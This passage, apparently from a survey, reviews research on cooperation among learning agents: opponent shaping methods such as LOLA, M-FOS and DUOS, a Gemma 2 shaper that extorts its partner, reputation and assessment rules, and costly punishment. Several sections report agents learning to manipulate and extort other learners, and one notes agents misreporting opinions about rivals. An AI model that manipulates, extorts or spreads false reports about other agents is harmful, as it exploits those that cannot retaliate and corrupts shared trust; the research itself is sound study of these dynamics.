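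Compte's equilibria also assume that both designers use the same kind of Q-learner and choose only its bias. A designer who could use a different algorithm might do better by exploiting the other designer's Q-learner. *Collusion by mistake* reports simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploited Q-learners that appeared to be colluding.

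## Agents that anticipate how their partners learn

The learners described so far treat their partner as part of a fixed environment, even when the partner is learning from the same games. But if the partner learns, an agent's actions now affect how the partner treats it later. A learning-aware agent takes this into account. Researchers use the term "opponent shaping" for its attempts to steer the partner. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as acting to manipulate another player's learning and the behaviour that follows from it.

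### Looking one step ahead

Suppose you and your partner play the donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, and each of you cooperates half the time, whatever the other does. Your partner adjusts only its overall chance of cooperating, with a learning rate of 0.4. You are considering two small changes to your strategy.

| Your strategy | Your payoff if your partner stays the same | Partner's chance of cooperating after one update | Your payoff after that update |
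|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.250 | 0.30 | 0.050 |
| After cooperation, cooperate 60% of the time | 0.225 | 0.34 | 0.073 |
| After defection, cooperate 40% of the time | 0.275 | 0.34 | 0.123 |

An independent learner responds only to the first column of payoffs. It becomes less forgiving and returns cooperation less often, so it drifts toward defection. A learning-aware agent responds to the last column, where returning cooperation more often raises its payoff because it slows the partner's drift toward defection. The agent still becomes less forgiving, so overall it moves toward tit-for-tat.

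Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a learning rule called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' strategies and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA adjusts it to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)),

where ∇₂V₂ is the slope of the partner's payoff in the partner's own strategy, and η is the partner's learning rate. The second argument is the strategy the partner will have after its next update. Because that update depends on θ₁, LOLA can choose θ₁ partly for its effect on what the partner learns.

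Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) recount that two LOLA agents learn a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues consider it crucial to this reciprocity that each agent calculates how its own behavior affects its partner's learning update. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the 2022 paper, proposes a refinement of LOLA called POLA.

LOLA needs its partner's payoffs and strategy, though it can estimate the strategy from play. It looks only one update ahead. It assumes that the partner is an independent learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about how the other learns. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt to being shaped.

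### Looking many updates ahead

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. In each turn, the paper's agent, M-FOS, picks a strategy for the next match, the two agents play the match, and the partner updates its own strategy. M-FOS tries to maximise its total payoff over all the matches. It doesn't need a formula for the partner's learning rule because it can observe how the partner changes.

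In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS rediscovered extortion, which uses retaliation to enforce an unequal share of the gains. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS first led an independent learner to cooperate consistently. It then alternated between extortion and plain defection, which kept the learner's behaviour fluctuating.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran M-FOS against an independent learner with the standard payoffs. M-FOS averaged 3.88 per round and the learner 1.08. The fixed extortion strategy described earlier would leave a fully cooperative partner with 1.91. A shaper can leave its partner with less because it keeps changing its strategy. A learner can always secure at least 1 against a fixed strategy by defecting, but M-FOS can switch before the learner adapts.

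### How extortion could lead to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation of how such agents could nevertheless end up cooperating. It has three steps:

1. Against an independent learner, the most profitable strategy is extortion. An agent can extort only a partner that cooperates, so it has to give the partner a reason to cooperate and can't simply defect.
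2. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more.
3. A population that contains both independent learners and learning-aware agents supplies both pressures. The independent learners draw agents away from mutual defection, and the learning-aware ones turn extortion into cooperation.

The second step is consistent with the earlier result that two extortioners both end up with the payoff for mutual defection, because that result is about fixed strategies. Suppose, in the donation game above, that an agent cooperates with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates and never after it defects. If the partner always cooperates, the agent earns 0.6 per round and the partner 0.3. Two such agents soon stop cooperating and earn nothing. However, each agent's degree of reciprocity, 0.8, is above the threshold c/b of 0.5, so each can raise its payoff by cooperating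 more often. If both keep learning, both become more cooperative.

Training against other shapers seems to help shapers cooperate with each other. Lee and colleagues paired M-FOS with SHAPER, a simpler method by Khan and colleagues, after each had trained only against independent learners. The two averaged 1.42 and 1.35, not much above mutual defection. Two M-FOS agents that had trained partly against independent learners and increasingly against each other averaged 2.99, almost full cooperation. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) similarly states that M-FOS usually exploits independent learners, but that two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

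Meulemans and colleagues use one network with a long memory. An independent learner updates after every batch of matches, while the learning-aware agent plays through many of these updates before making its own, so it sees how its partner changes. If the partner learns from a large batch, each move affects it only slightly. The method adds these effects together because averaging would make them vanish.

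The evidence for the third step is weaker. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method, for which no code is available, and reproduced its ability to shape an independent learner, but they could not reproduce cooperation in a mixed population. This leaves the cooperation result without independent support but doesn't refute it, because they were testing a competitor to their own method and their reconstruction may have missed details.

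### Agents that have to work out who they are facing

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, including Meulemans, tested the same explanation with a simpler training method in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents are small sequence models, neural networks that take the whole match so far as input before each move. They play 100-round matches of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, which gives payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

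A learning agent plays half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed player whose memory-one strategy is drawn uniformly at random. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has, so it must work this out from the partner's moves.

An agent trained this way can adapt to its partner during a match, although its weights change only between matches. This adaptation, called in-context learning, gives the agent two roles that earlier methods assigned to different agents. It acts like an independent learner within a match, so a partner can extort it, and its weight updates over many matches can teach it to extort others.

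Weis and colleagues trained agents in two ways. The first used A2C, a standard algorithm for independent learners. In the second, the network learned to predict the next moves and payoffs, and it trained on 200,000 matches between random players before playing. During play, it simulated 15 rounds ahead for each possible move and shifted its choice slightly toward the better one. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 random seeds.

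Two changes to the training made cooperation collapse:

- **Identity labels.** At the start of each match, the agents learned whether they faced another learning agent or a fixed player, and in the second case they also saw its exact strategy. They ended in mutual defection.
- **No random players.** The agents trained only against another learning agent, and the predictive agents no longer studied matches between random players. These agents also ended in mutual defection.

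A plausible explanation for the first result is that a labelled agent can prepare one response for learning agents and doesn't need to adjust it during the match. If a partner's cooperation doesn't affect how the agent plays, the partner has no reason to cooperate. Without random players, agents have little reason to learn to adapt.

### Testing the mechanism in stages

These comparisons show what cooperation depends on, but they don't show that extortion causes it. Weis and colleagues therefore built up the process one stage at a time.

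The researchers first trained an agent only against random memory-one players. It found the best reply to particular fixed strategies within a single match. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it, taking a larger share of the payoffs by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Mutual cooperation pays 1 per round. The predictive extorter earned about 0.9 and the A2C extorter about 1.25, so only the A2C extorter did better than it would have under mutual cooperation.

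Finally, two extorters trained against each other. Both became more cooperative during each match, and their weight updates then reinforced this change from one match to the next. This is a direct observation of the second step of the explanation.

Cooperation clearly increased among the predictive agents over 10 seeds. The A2C agents also moved toward cooperation at first, but depending on the seed, some pairs later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The pairs in this last stage had also stopped meeting random players, which may have weakened their ability to adapt.

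The matches also had a fixed length, which can encourage defection near the end. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might not behave that way.

### What to vary in training

The experiments suggest that a designer should train agents with other learners and many kinds of fixed-strategy partners, give them enough memory to tell these partners apart, and withhold any labels that distinguish them. Baker's agents also learned reciprocity when they had to judge a partner by its behaviour. Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated less when their partners changed, but they remembered only one round, which is too little to recognise most strategies.

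The experiment with labels also somewhat supports the forum proposal's plan to teach agents to ignore appearances. If agents can reliably see what kind of partner they have, they may treat each kind differently and stop responding to their partner's actions.

However, training with varied partners does not make an agent cooperate with everyone. Partway through training, the agents in Weis and colleagues' main experiment still tried to extort each other at the start of a match, then became more cooperative. When they recognised a player with a fixed strategy that didn't resemble tit-for-tat, they mostly defected.

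### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) repeated the first step of the explanation with Gemma 2, a small language model with about two billion parameters. Two copies of the model played repeated games, each producing one token per round. The ordinary copy received the last round's moves and updated its weights every 20 rounds. The other copy, the shaper, also received a running count of past outcomes and updated only after its partner had updated five times.

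When both copies learned in the ordinary way, they settled on mutual defection and earned 1 each. With a shaper, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held its cooperation at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and slowly reduced it further. It did almost equally well against partners that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past outcomes did not have this effect, so the shaper's extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

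Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train language models that cooperate and also resist exploitation. Ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in all of the study's three games, even though the models tended to cooperate before training. LOLA is impractical at this scale because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, so they used Advantage Alignment, which some of the same researchers had developed for small networks.

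An advantage measures how much better a move turned out than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁(t) + βδ · A₂(t) · Σ δᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, δ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the effect, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. The sum is positive if the match has gone well for the agent so far and negative if it has gone badly.

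Suppose a helpful move has an advantage of −0.5 for you and +1 for your partner, and βδ is 1. If your past advantages sum to +2, the total is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so training reinforces the move. If they sum to −2, the total is −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, so training discourages the move. An agent trained this way learns to help a partner when the match has gone well and to hurt it when the match has gone badly, which amounts to reciprocity.

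The agents also trained against earlier versions of themselves, as Baker's did. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the finished agent plays without them. Piche and colleagues report that their agents learned to cooperate and to punish greedy players. When the researchers stopped updating one agent and trained an ordinary learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and became more cooperative. Greedy agents did exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, when it ran with little reasoning.

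To handle more than two agents, the method adds one such term for each partner. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied it to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, and report higher total wealth than ordinary learners achieved. They first had to multiply the simulated effect of climate spending by 70, because by default the simulation hardly posed a dilemma.

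Advantage Alignment also lacks independent confirmation. Lee and colleagues rebuilt it for small networks in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but none of their six runs reproduced the original result. They had no released code for that experiment, and they did not test the language-model version.

### Learning how to learn

LOLA and Advantage Alignment were designed by hand, but Lee and colleagues used training to find a learning rule, DUOS. It is a small network that takes the agent's own record of the last match as input and then changes the agent's chance of cooperating in each situation. It has no access to the partner's strategy, payoffs or learning rule. Each agent starts from a random strategy, so anything it learns comes from the rule.

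The training score was the agent's payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches. At first, the agent faced a copy in 40% of lifetimes, an independent learner in another 40%, and players that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected in the rest. Later rounds added opponents trained to exploit the rule.

In tests against an independent learner, DUOS and the learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. To check whether DUOS's final strategy alone could explain this, the researchers replayed the games with DUOS using that strategy from the first match. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so it was the changes in DUOS's strategy over the matches that had made the learner cooperative.

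By contrast, two copies of DUOS playing each other cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% at the end. Rules from separate training runs cooperated about as much when paired. The same rule can therefore exploit one partner and cooperate with another without a label identifying the partner.

However, that cooperation did not emerge from selfishness alone, because the designers had in effect built in a bias toward cooperating with copies. When copies trained together, each agent's score was the average of both payoffs. This weights the partner's payoff equally with the agent's own, which is enough to make cooperation dominant in a single round of this game.

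DUOS cooperated less with other learning-aware agents, which never shared its score. It averaged 1.73 to M-FOS's 2.00, and 1.93 to SHAPER's 2.13. Full cooperation would have given each player 3.

### Partners who cannot answer in kind

An agent that can shape its partner toward cooperation can also exploit that partner, as the results for independent learners show. The table gives average payoffs from Lee and colleagues' tournament, in which each agent receives 1 when both defect and 3 when both cooperate.

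| Shaping method | Shaper's payoff | Independent learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |

Meulemans and colleagues point out that adding a learning-aware agent to a group of independent learners often benefits everyone, because it prevents mutual defection. LOLA is an example, since its partner earns far more than 1. But among these five methods, the more a shaper earns, the less its partner gets. DUOS's partner does worse than under mutual defection, and the language model that Garcia Segura and colleagues paired with a shaper did worse still.

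These partners are unusually easy to exploit because they follow the gradient of their own payoff without modeling why it keeps changing. People sometimes refuse to cooperate with an extortioner, even when refusing leaves them worse off. An agent trained to resist exploitation could do the same, but this would protect only partners that are able to resist.

A designer can also change the shaper's rewards. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation above its other payoffs and left its partner's payoffs unchanged. All runs then reached mutual cooperation, and the partner earned 2.86 instead of 0.10. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to the shaper cooperating while its partner defects. A reward for mutual cooperation avoids that outcome because the shaper receives it only if its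 partner also cooperates.

Without such a change, the forum proposal conflicts with the explanation by Meulemans and colleagues. The proposal's agents are supposed to learn to respect weaker partners, but in that explanation, cooperation depends on a supply of partners that agents can extort, and those are the weaker ones.

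## Reputation and cooperation with strangers

An agent has a selfish reason to treat a weak partner well if stronger agents will hear about it. For example, Ann helps Bob, who may never be able to repay her, because Carla will learn of it and help Ann later. This mechanism, called indirect reciprocity, lets agents cooperate without a shared history because each has a reputation based on how it has treated others.

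Suppose you play the donation game with a new partner every round, and everyone helps only partners with a good reputation. Refusing a good partner saves you the cost c, but if word gets out, your next partner refuses you and you lose the benefit b. If others hear of a refusal with probability q, helping is the better choice when

qδb ≥ c.

With b = 5, c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, cooperation can be sustained if others learn of at least about one defection in five. This condition does not depend on the current partner's strength, because a witness can report the defection. The forum proposal relies on this to protect its weaker agents.

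Witnesses must also agree on what an act reveals about the agent. If an agent refuses to help a known cheat, some witnesses might conclude that the agent is a cheat too, while others might think it is punishing the cheat fairly.

### Assessment rules

An assessment rule determines whether an action gives the actor a good or bad reputation. The simplest rule, image scoring, uses only the action. Other rules also use the recipient's reputation, and some add the actor's previous reputation. Four rules that use at most the action and the recipient's reputation appear often in this research. Each cell gives the actor's new reputation.

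| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The rules differ only in how they treat dealings with bad agents. Suppose Bob has a bad reputation and Ann refuses to help him. In the next round she meets Carla, who helps only good agents. Again b is 5 and c is 1.

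Under image scoring, Ann's refusal gives her a bad reputation, so Carla refuses her. Ann has saved 1 and lost 5. Refusing Ann gives Carla a bad reputation too, so the next agent she meets will refuse her.

Under stern judging, Ann's refusal to help Bob earns her a good reputation, and Carla helps her. If Ann had helped Bob, her payoff would have dropped by 1 and Carla would not have helped her.

Image scoring has the same weakness as tit-for-tat. An agent's new reputation depends only on what it did, so it gains as much from helping a bad agent as from helping a good one. A selfish agent therefore has no reason to withhold help from defectors, and if nobody withholds help, a good reputation brings no benefit.

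Mistakes are also as damaging as they are between tit-for-tat players. Suppose everyone helps only good agents, and the public record shows the wrong reputation with a small probability χ. Under image scoring, each agent takes on its last partner's reputation unless there is an error, so the share of good agents settles at one half, however rare errors are. Shunning gives the same result because it differs from image scoring only when someone helps a bad agent, which nobody here does. Under stern judging and simple standing, these agents always earn a good reputation, so the share is 1 − χ, or 99.9% with one error in a thousand.

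### Reputation alone was not enough

Agents may not learn to cooperate even under a rule that can sustain cooperation. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether ten Q-learners that met at random would learn to cooperate in the donation game. The researchers fixed stern judging as the assessment rule and made every agent's reputation public, with one error in a thousand. The learners had a discount factor of 0.99, explored in 10% of their moves, and trained for 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters.

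Agents that learned from their own payoffs cooperated hardly more than under a rule that gives everyone a bad reputation when the benefit of cooperating was five times the cost. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%. Models in which agents copy successful others predict 70% to 75% cooperation when the benefit is five times the cost.

The failure occurs because defection remains an equilibrium. If nobody pays attention to reputations, a good one brings no benefit, so nobody has a reason to earn one. Impatience can't explain the failure, since the condition above requires a discount factor of only 0.2.

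Anastassacos and colleagues describe two coordination problems. Agents have to agree on what a label means and on which assessment rule to use.

The first problem arises because "good" and "bad" are only names for 1 and 0. Under stern judging, a population can cooperate by helping only agents labelled good, or by helping only agents labelled bad. In the second case, everyone who follows the convention receives a bad label, so they all help each other. If half the population follows each convention, each half helps its own members and refuses to help the others.

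Adding fixed agents that always helped partners with good reputations and refused those with bad ones solved this problem. With a benefit five times the cost, cooperation rose suddenly once these agents made up 20% of the population, and the learners adopted the same strategy. The payoffs predict this threshold. If only the fixed agents care about reputation, a good reputation helps you only when you meet one of them. With two among the nine agents you could meet, it is worth 0.99 × 2/9 × 5 = 1.1, just above the cost of 1, but with one it is worth only 0.55.

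The other remedy was an extra reward. Each agent trained on

αU + (1 − α)S,

where U is its actual payoff and S is what its strategy would earn against a copy of itself. At a ratio of five, the copy contributes 4 if the strategy cooperates with it and 0 if it defects. This is a bias toward cooperation built into the reward, and it raised cooperation to at most 75%. It didn't settle what the labels meant, because an agent following either convention cooperates with its copy. The paper is inconsistent about the best setting, naming both 0.6 and 0.8 for α. When 5% of agents were fixed and α was 0.6, cooperation reached at least 90%.

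The second coordination problem was harder. In another version, a randomly chosen agent judged each encounter and had to learn how, with no direct reward for judging well. The agents didn't learn to cooperate on their own. With half the population fixed, cooperation among the learners was only 30%, and adding the extra reward raised it to 80%. In about three quarters of cases, the learners settled on image scoring combined with helping only good agents. The paper calls this combination stable, but under image scoring a selfish agent would do better to help bad agents too.

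### A more optimistic result

More recent experiments suggest that these learners failed partly because of how they were built. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports preliminary results for 500 Q-learners that could see both their own reputation and their partner's. They learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but ended up defecting under image scoring and shunning. Unlike the other two rules, the successful ones keep agents in good standing when they refuse to help defectors.

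At first, agents that defected competed with agents that helped only partners with good reputations. Once enough agents helped selectively, the rest quickly did the same. This tipping point required fewer selective agents under stern judging than under simple standing.

Chiva Gil found that cooperation depended on both the information given to the learners and the way they updated their values. Cooperation was more likely when updates were partly random or when the effective learning rate depended on how often a situation arose. The 2021 study's description of its learning rule lists only the partner's reputation as the learner's situation. An agent that can't see its own reputation will struggle to connect refusing help now with not getting help later, which may partly explain the earlier failure.

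### Letting agents assign the reputations

An assessment rule that works in one environment may fail in another, so some researchers let agents learn the rule. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent two neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, and the other scores each neighbour between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the scores it receives. The method, called LR2, multiplies the agent's payoff by

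β + (1 − β)P.

The main results use β = 0.6, so an agent with a reputation of 0 trains on 60% of its payoff and one with a reputation of 1 trains on all of it. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. If the temptation T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, is 1.3, a defector with a reputation of 0 trains on 0.78 when it exploits a cooperator, while a cooperator with a reputation of 1 trains on 1 when both cooperate. Once reputations reflect behaviour, defecting against a cooperator no longer gives the higher reward, and the only remaining problem is whether agents can trust each other to cooperate.

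The designers also set the meaning of a high score by making agents with high scores earn more. This solved the first of the two coordination problems in advance, but the agents still had to learn who deserved a high score. The scoring network learns from how well the agent does with each neighbour compared with its average neighbour, and it is penalised for disagreeing with others who score the same agent. A small penalty worked best, while a large one produced the least cooperation at the highest temptation tested.

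Most experiments used 400 agents on a grid, each playing with four neighbours. By the end of training, defectors had reputations below 0.1, while cooperators averaged around 0.75 even at the highest temptation. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, with the payoff for cooperating with a defector fixed at −0.33.

| | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2 (β = 0.6) | 82 | 55 | 33 | 15 |
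| LR2, stronger effect of reputation (β = 0.5) | 98 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| LR2, weaker effect (β = 0.7) | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LR2, 10% of agents ignore the reputation reward | 35 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed image scoring | 80 | 53 | 28 | 11 |
| Fixed simple standing | 52 | 47 | 42 | 37 |
| Fixed stern judging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight the designers gave to reputation affected cooperation more than anything the agents learned. Lowering β from 0.7 to 0.5 raised cooperation at T = 1.3 from 15% to 98%. In a separate test, with T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, agents that could see reputations but trained on their true payoffs never cooperated, while LR2 reached 98% cooperation. In a milder dilemma, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, seeing reputations was enough for 95% cooperation.

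LR2's results are also close to those of fixed image scoring, which suggests that the agents learned something similar. Simple standing does better than LR2 at the two highest temptations, although Ren and colleagues write that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed rules.

Selfish newcomers would seriously reduce cooperation. When a tenth of the agents trained on their true payoffs, cooperation at T = 1.30 fell from 82% to 35%, and when three tenths did, it disappeared. When each agent met one or four randomly chosen strangers per round, almost all agents cooperated at all four temptation levels, but none did when each met eight.

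### Reputation without a reward for having one

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects to LR2's reward because it penalizes cooperators more for being exploited by a defector if they have a good reputation. A cooperator with a good reputation trains on its full loss, while one with a bad reputation trains on only part of it.

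COOPER, a method published in June 2026, uses only the game's payoffs. The designers supplied a network of social contacts, a score from −1 to 1 that starts at 0, and two modules for updating it. One combines the opinions of an agent's contacts, and the other uses the agent's last two encounters with the partner being scored. Nothing in the design makes a high score better than a low one, so the agents have to work out what the scores mean and how to assign them.

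Song and colleagues first placed one COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed strategies. Two always cooperated, two defected unless their partner had a high reputation, and five played a version of tit-for-tat that also took reputation into account. The COOPER agent mostly cooperated, but slightly less with the two that always cooperated. Defecting against those two every time would have damaged its reputation with the others. This is direct evidence that reputation can partly protect partners that never retaliate.

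Ten COOPER agents learning together on a network with a few highly connected agents reached a cooperation rate of about 73% in a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. On a fully connected network, an agent cooperates if its partner's score is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. This resembles ordinary reciprocity, except that, strangely, cooperating with a partner lowers that partner's score by about 1 and defecting raises it by about 1.

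Two agents that start with scores of 0 therefore cooperate, which lowers both scores to −1. They then defect, which returns both scores to 0, and the cycle repeats. They cooperate in half the rounds and earn an average of 0.1 per round, compared with 0.2 if they always cooperated.

Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium in which any deviation lowers the deviator's total payoff, but their two-player example shows only a tie. The table extends the example to a partner that never cooperates, while A follows the learned pattern throughout.

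| What B does | B's payoffs in rounds 1 to 4 | B's total | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pattern | 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Defects in round 1, then follows the pattern | 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always defects | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

B's score depends on how A treated B, not on how B treated A. A therefore cooperates every second round whatever B does, so B does best by always defecting. The trained agents also use gossip and their own scores, so they may resist a defector better than this two-player summary suggests. Even so, a cooperation rate of 50% or more is weak evidence that agents have learned to reward good behaviour.

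Unlike highly connected agents, those with few contacts always cooperated unless both sides had cooperated in the last encounter, in which case they cooperated only some of the time. This also differs greatly from the established assessment rules, under which agents generally cooperate with partners who have just cooperated.

Cooperation depended on the set-up. It fell from 73% with 10 agents to 40% with 30 and 34% with 60, even though the researchers lengthened the episodes so that each pair still met about five times. They suspect that gossip takes longer to spread in larger networks. With 10 agents, cooperation fell to 38% when all scores started at 1 instead of 0, and to 47% when agents could misreport their opinions. An agent in the forum's world would have a strong incentive to spread false reports about its rivals.

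### Choosing a rule after seeing a few acts

A designer could have one learner choose the assessment rule for everyone, instead of letting each agent judge for itself. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026), a work in progress from May, examines how much such a learner needs to observe.

The population has 100 agents, each of which always cooperates, always defects, or helps only agents with a good reputation. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more rather than learn from their own experience. At each step, the central learner sees a sample of recent acts and picks one of the 16 rules that judge an act by the recipient's reputation. Its reward is the population's level of cooperation. The designers supplied the possible rules and the goal, and the learner had to learn which rule suits which population.

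The learner sees agents' actions but not their strategies. An agent that helps a recipient with a good reputation may help everyone, or only recipients with good reputations. An agent that refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation may also be discriminating by reputation, or it may always defect. The learner needs to see how agents treat both kinds of recipient before it can estimate the mix of strategies.

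When the learner saw only one act before each choice, it did about as well as picking rules at random. Cooperation generally rose as the sample grew to 1,000 acts, and the learner could then lead populations to cooperate from a wider range of starting points. It still couldn't do this in populations made up mostly of unconditional cooperators and defectors, because reputation only has an effect if some agents act on it, and very few in these populations did.

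Even with many observations, the learner did worse than keeping image scoring or stern judging throughout. A designer who already knows a good rule would do better to keep it fixed. But designers can't assume that a rule will work in a new setting. Stern judging did well in this population and among Chiva Gil's Q-learners, but it produced no cooperation on the grid that Ren and colleagues used.

### Reputation as a weight on neighbours' payoffs

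Reputation can also change what an agent learns from, even if no agent uses it to decide whom to help. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues study this in *Emergence of cooperation* (August 2026), using a model of 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid. Each agent chooses one move per round and plays it against all four neighbours.

The payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + d for defecting against a cooperator and −d for cooperating with a defector. This is a donation game in which a player who helps loses d and the partner gains 1 + d. Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1, which in the standard setting rises by 0.1 each time the agent cooperates and falls by 0.1 each time it defects. The agent sees how many of the five agents in its neighbourhood, including itself, cooperated in the last round.

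The reward for learning is

(1 − w) × own payoff + w × neighbours' average payoff,

where w is the average reputation of the four neighbours. An agent surrounded by defectors learns from its own payoff alone. An agent whose neighbours all have perfect reputations learns only from theirs.

Up to d = 0.42, the population can reach full cooperation. As d rises further, the population soon switches abruptly to full defection. Near the transition, the outcome depends on chance. At d = 0.47, some runs ended in complete defection and others at about 80% cooperation. In some runs just below the transition, cooperation almost vanished, then recovered over about 100,000 steps as clusters of cooperators formed and spread.

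Zhao and colleagues say that their model leaves the payoffs unchanged and promotes cooperation without rewarding it directly. That is true of the payoffs in the game, but not of the reward from which the agents learn. Cooperating costs an agent d per game on average. It raises the neighbours' average payoff by (1 + d)/4, because each neighbour gets help in one of its four games. Cooperating therefore increases the agent's reward within the same round when w(1 + d)/4 exceeds (1 − w)d, that is, when

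w > 4d/(1 + 5d).

At d = 0.42, the threshold is an average reputation of 0.54 among an agent's neighbours. Above it, cooperating gives the agent a higher reward than defecting, even if it ignores the future and doesn't care about its own reputation. Its reward no longer creates a dilemma, just as when a designer directly gives agents a share of their partners' payoffs.

Average reputation starts at 0.5, so when d is above one third, a typical agent begins below the threshold. The population must then build clusters of good reputation through exploration and learning, and the simulations show when it succeeds. The spread of cooperation is therefore a real result of the model, but the preference for cooperating in a good neighbourhood comes from the formula.

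That preference also gives little protection against a selfish outsider. Suppose everyone has a perfect reputation except one permanent defector, whose reputation is 0. Each of its neighbours has three good neighbours and one bad one, so w is 0.75. At d = 0.42, that w is well above the threshold, so cooperating still gives them the higher reward. The defector earns 1.42 per game, while most cooperators earn 1. Its neighbours would have an immediate incentive to stop cooperating only if two of the four agents around them had lost their reputations. Stopping would also withdraw help from the neighbours who had done nothing wrong.

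## Punishing defectors and choosing partners

In the earlier sections, agents punish a defector by withdrawing cooperation, which never lowers their own payoff in that round and usually raises it. They could also give up some of their own payoff to reduce the defector's, which researchers call costly punishment, or leave and play with someone else.

### Paying to harm a defector

The standard example of punishment comes from the public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot that grows before everyone receives an equal share. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes a version in which a player can spend 1 token to take 3 from another player.

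Fines are most useful in groups. Between two players, defecting back hurts only the defector, but in a group of five, a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the other three. *When Punishment Pays* uses this point to answer an earlier study of repeated two-player games, in which players who punished earned less than those who didn't. Pairs can already cooperate fully with strategies such as tit-for-tat, so fines could only lower the players' payoffs.

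Either the victim (direct punishment) or a bystander (third-party punishment) can impose the fine. Third-party punishment matters for the weaker agents in the forum proposal because bystanders can protect victims who are too weak to retaliate.

### Why agents avoid punishing

Suppose five players share a pot that triples, and you pay 1 token to fine a free-rider, who then starts contributing 1 token per round. Everyone's share rises by 0.6 tokens per round. You recover your cost after two rounds, but you would have done better if someone else had paid for the fine. If everybody waits for someone else to pay, nobody punishes, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

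One solution is to punish those who fail to punish. Axelrod called such rules metanorms, and *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) explains that they treat a failure to punish as a defection against the community. But then someone has to punish those who don't enforce the metanorm, and so on. Players can avoid this regress by paying into a punishment fund before the game, which shows who hasn't contributed even if nobody has defected yet.

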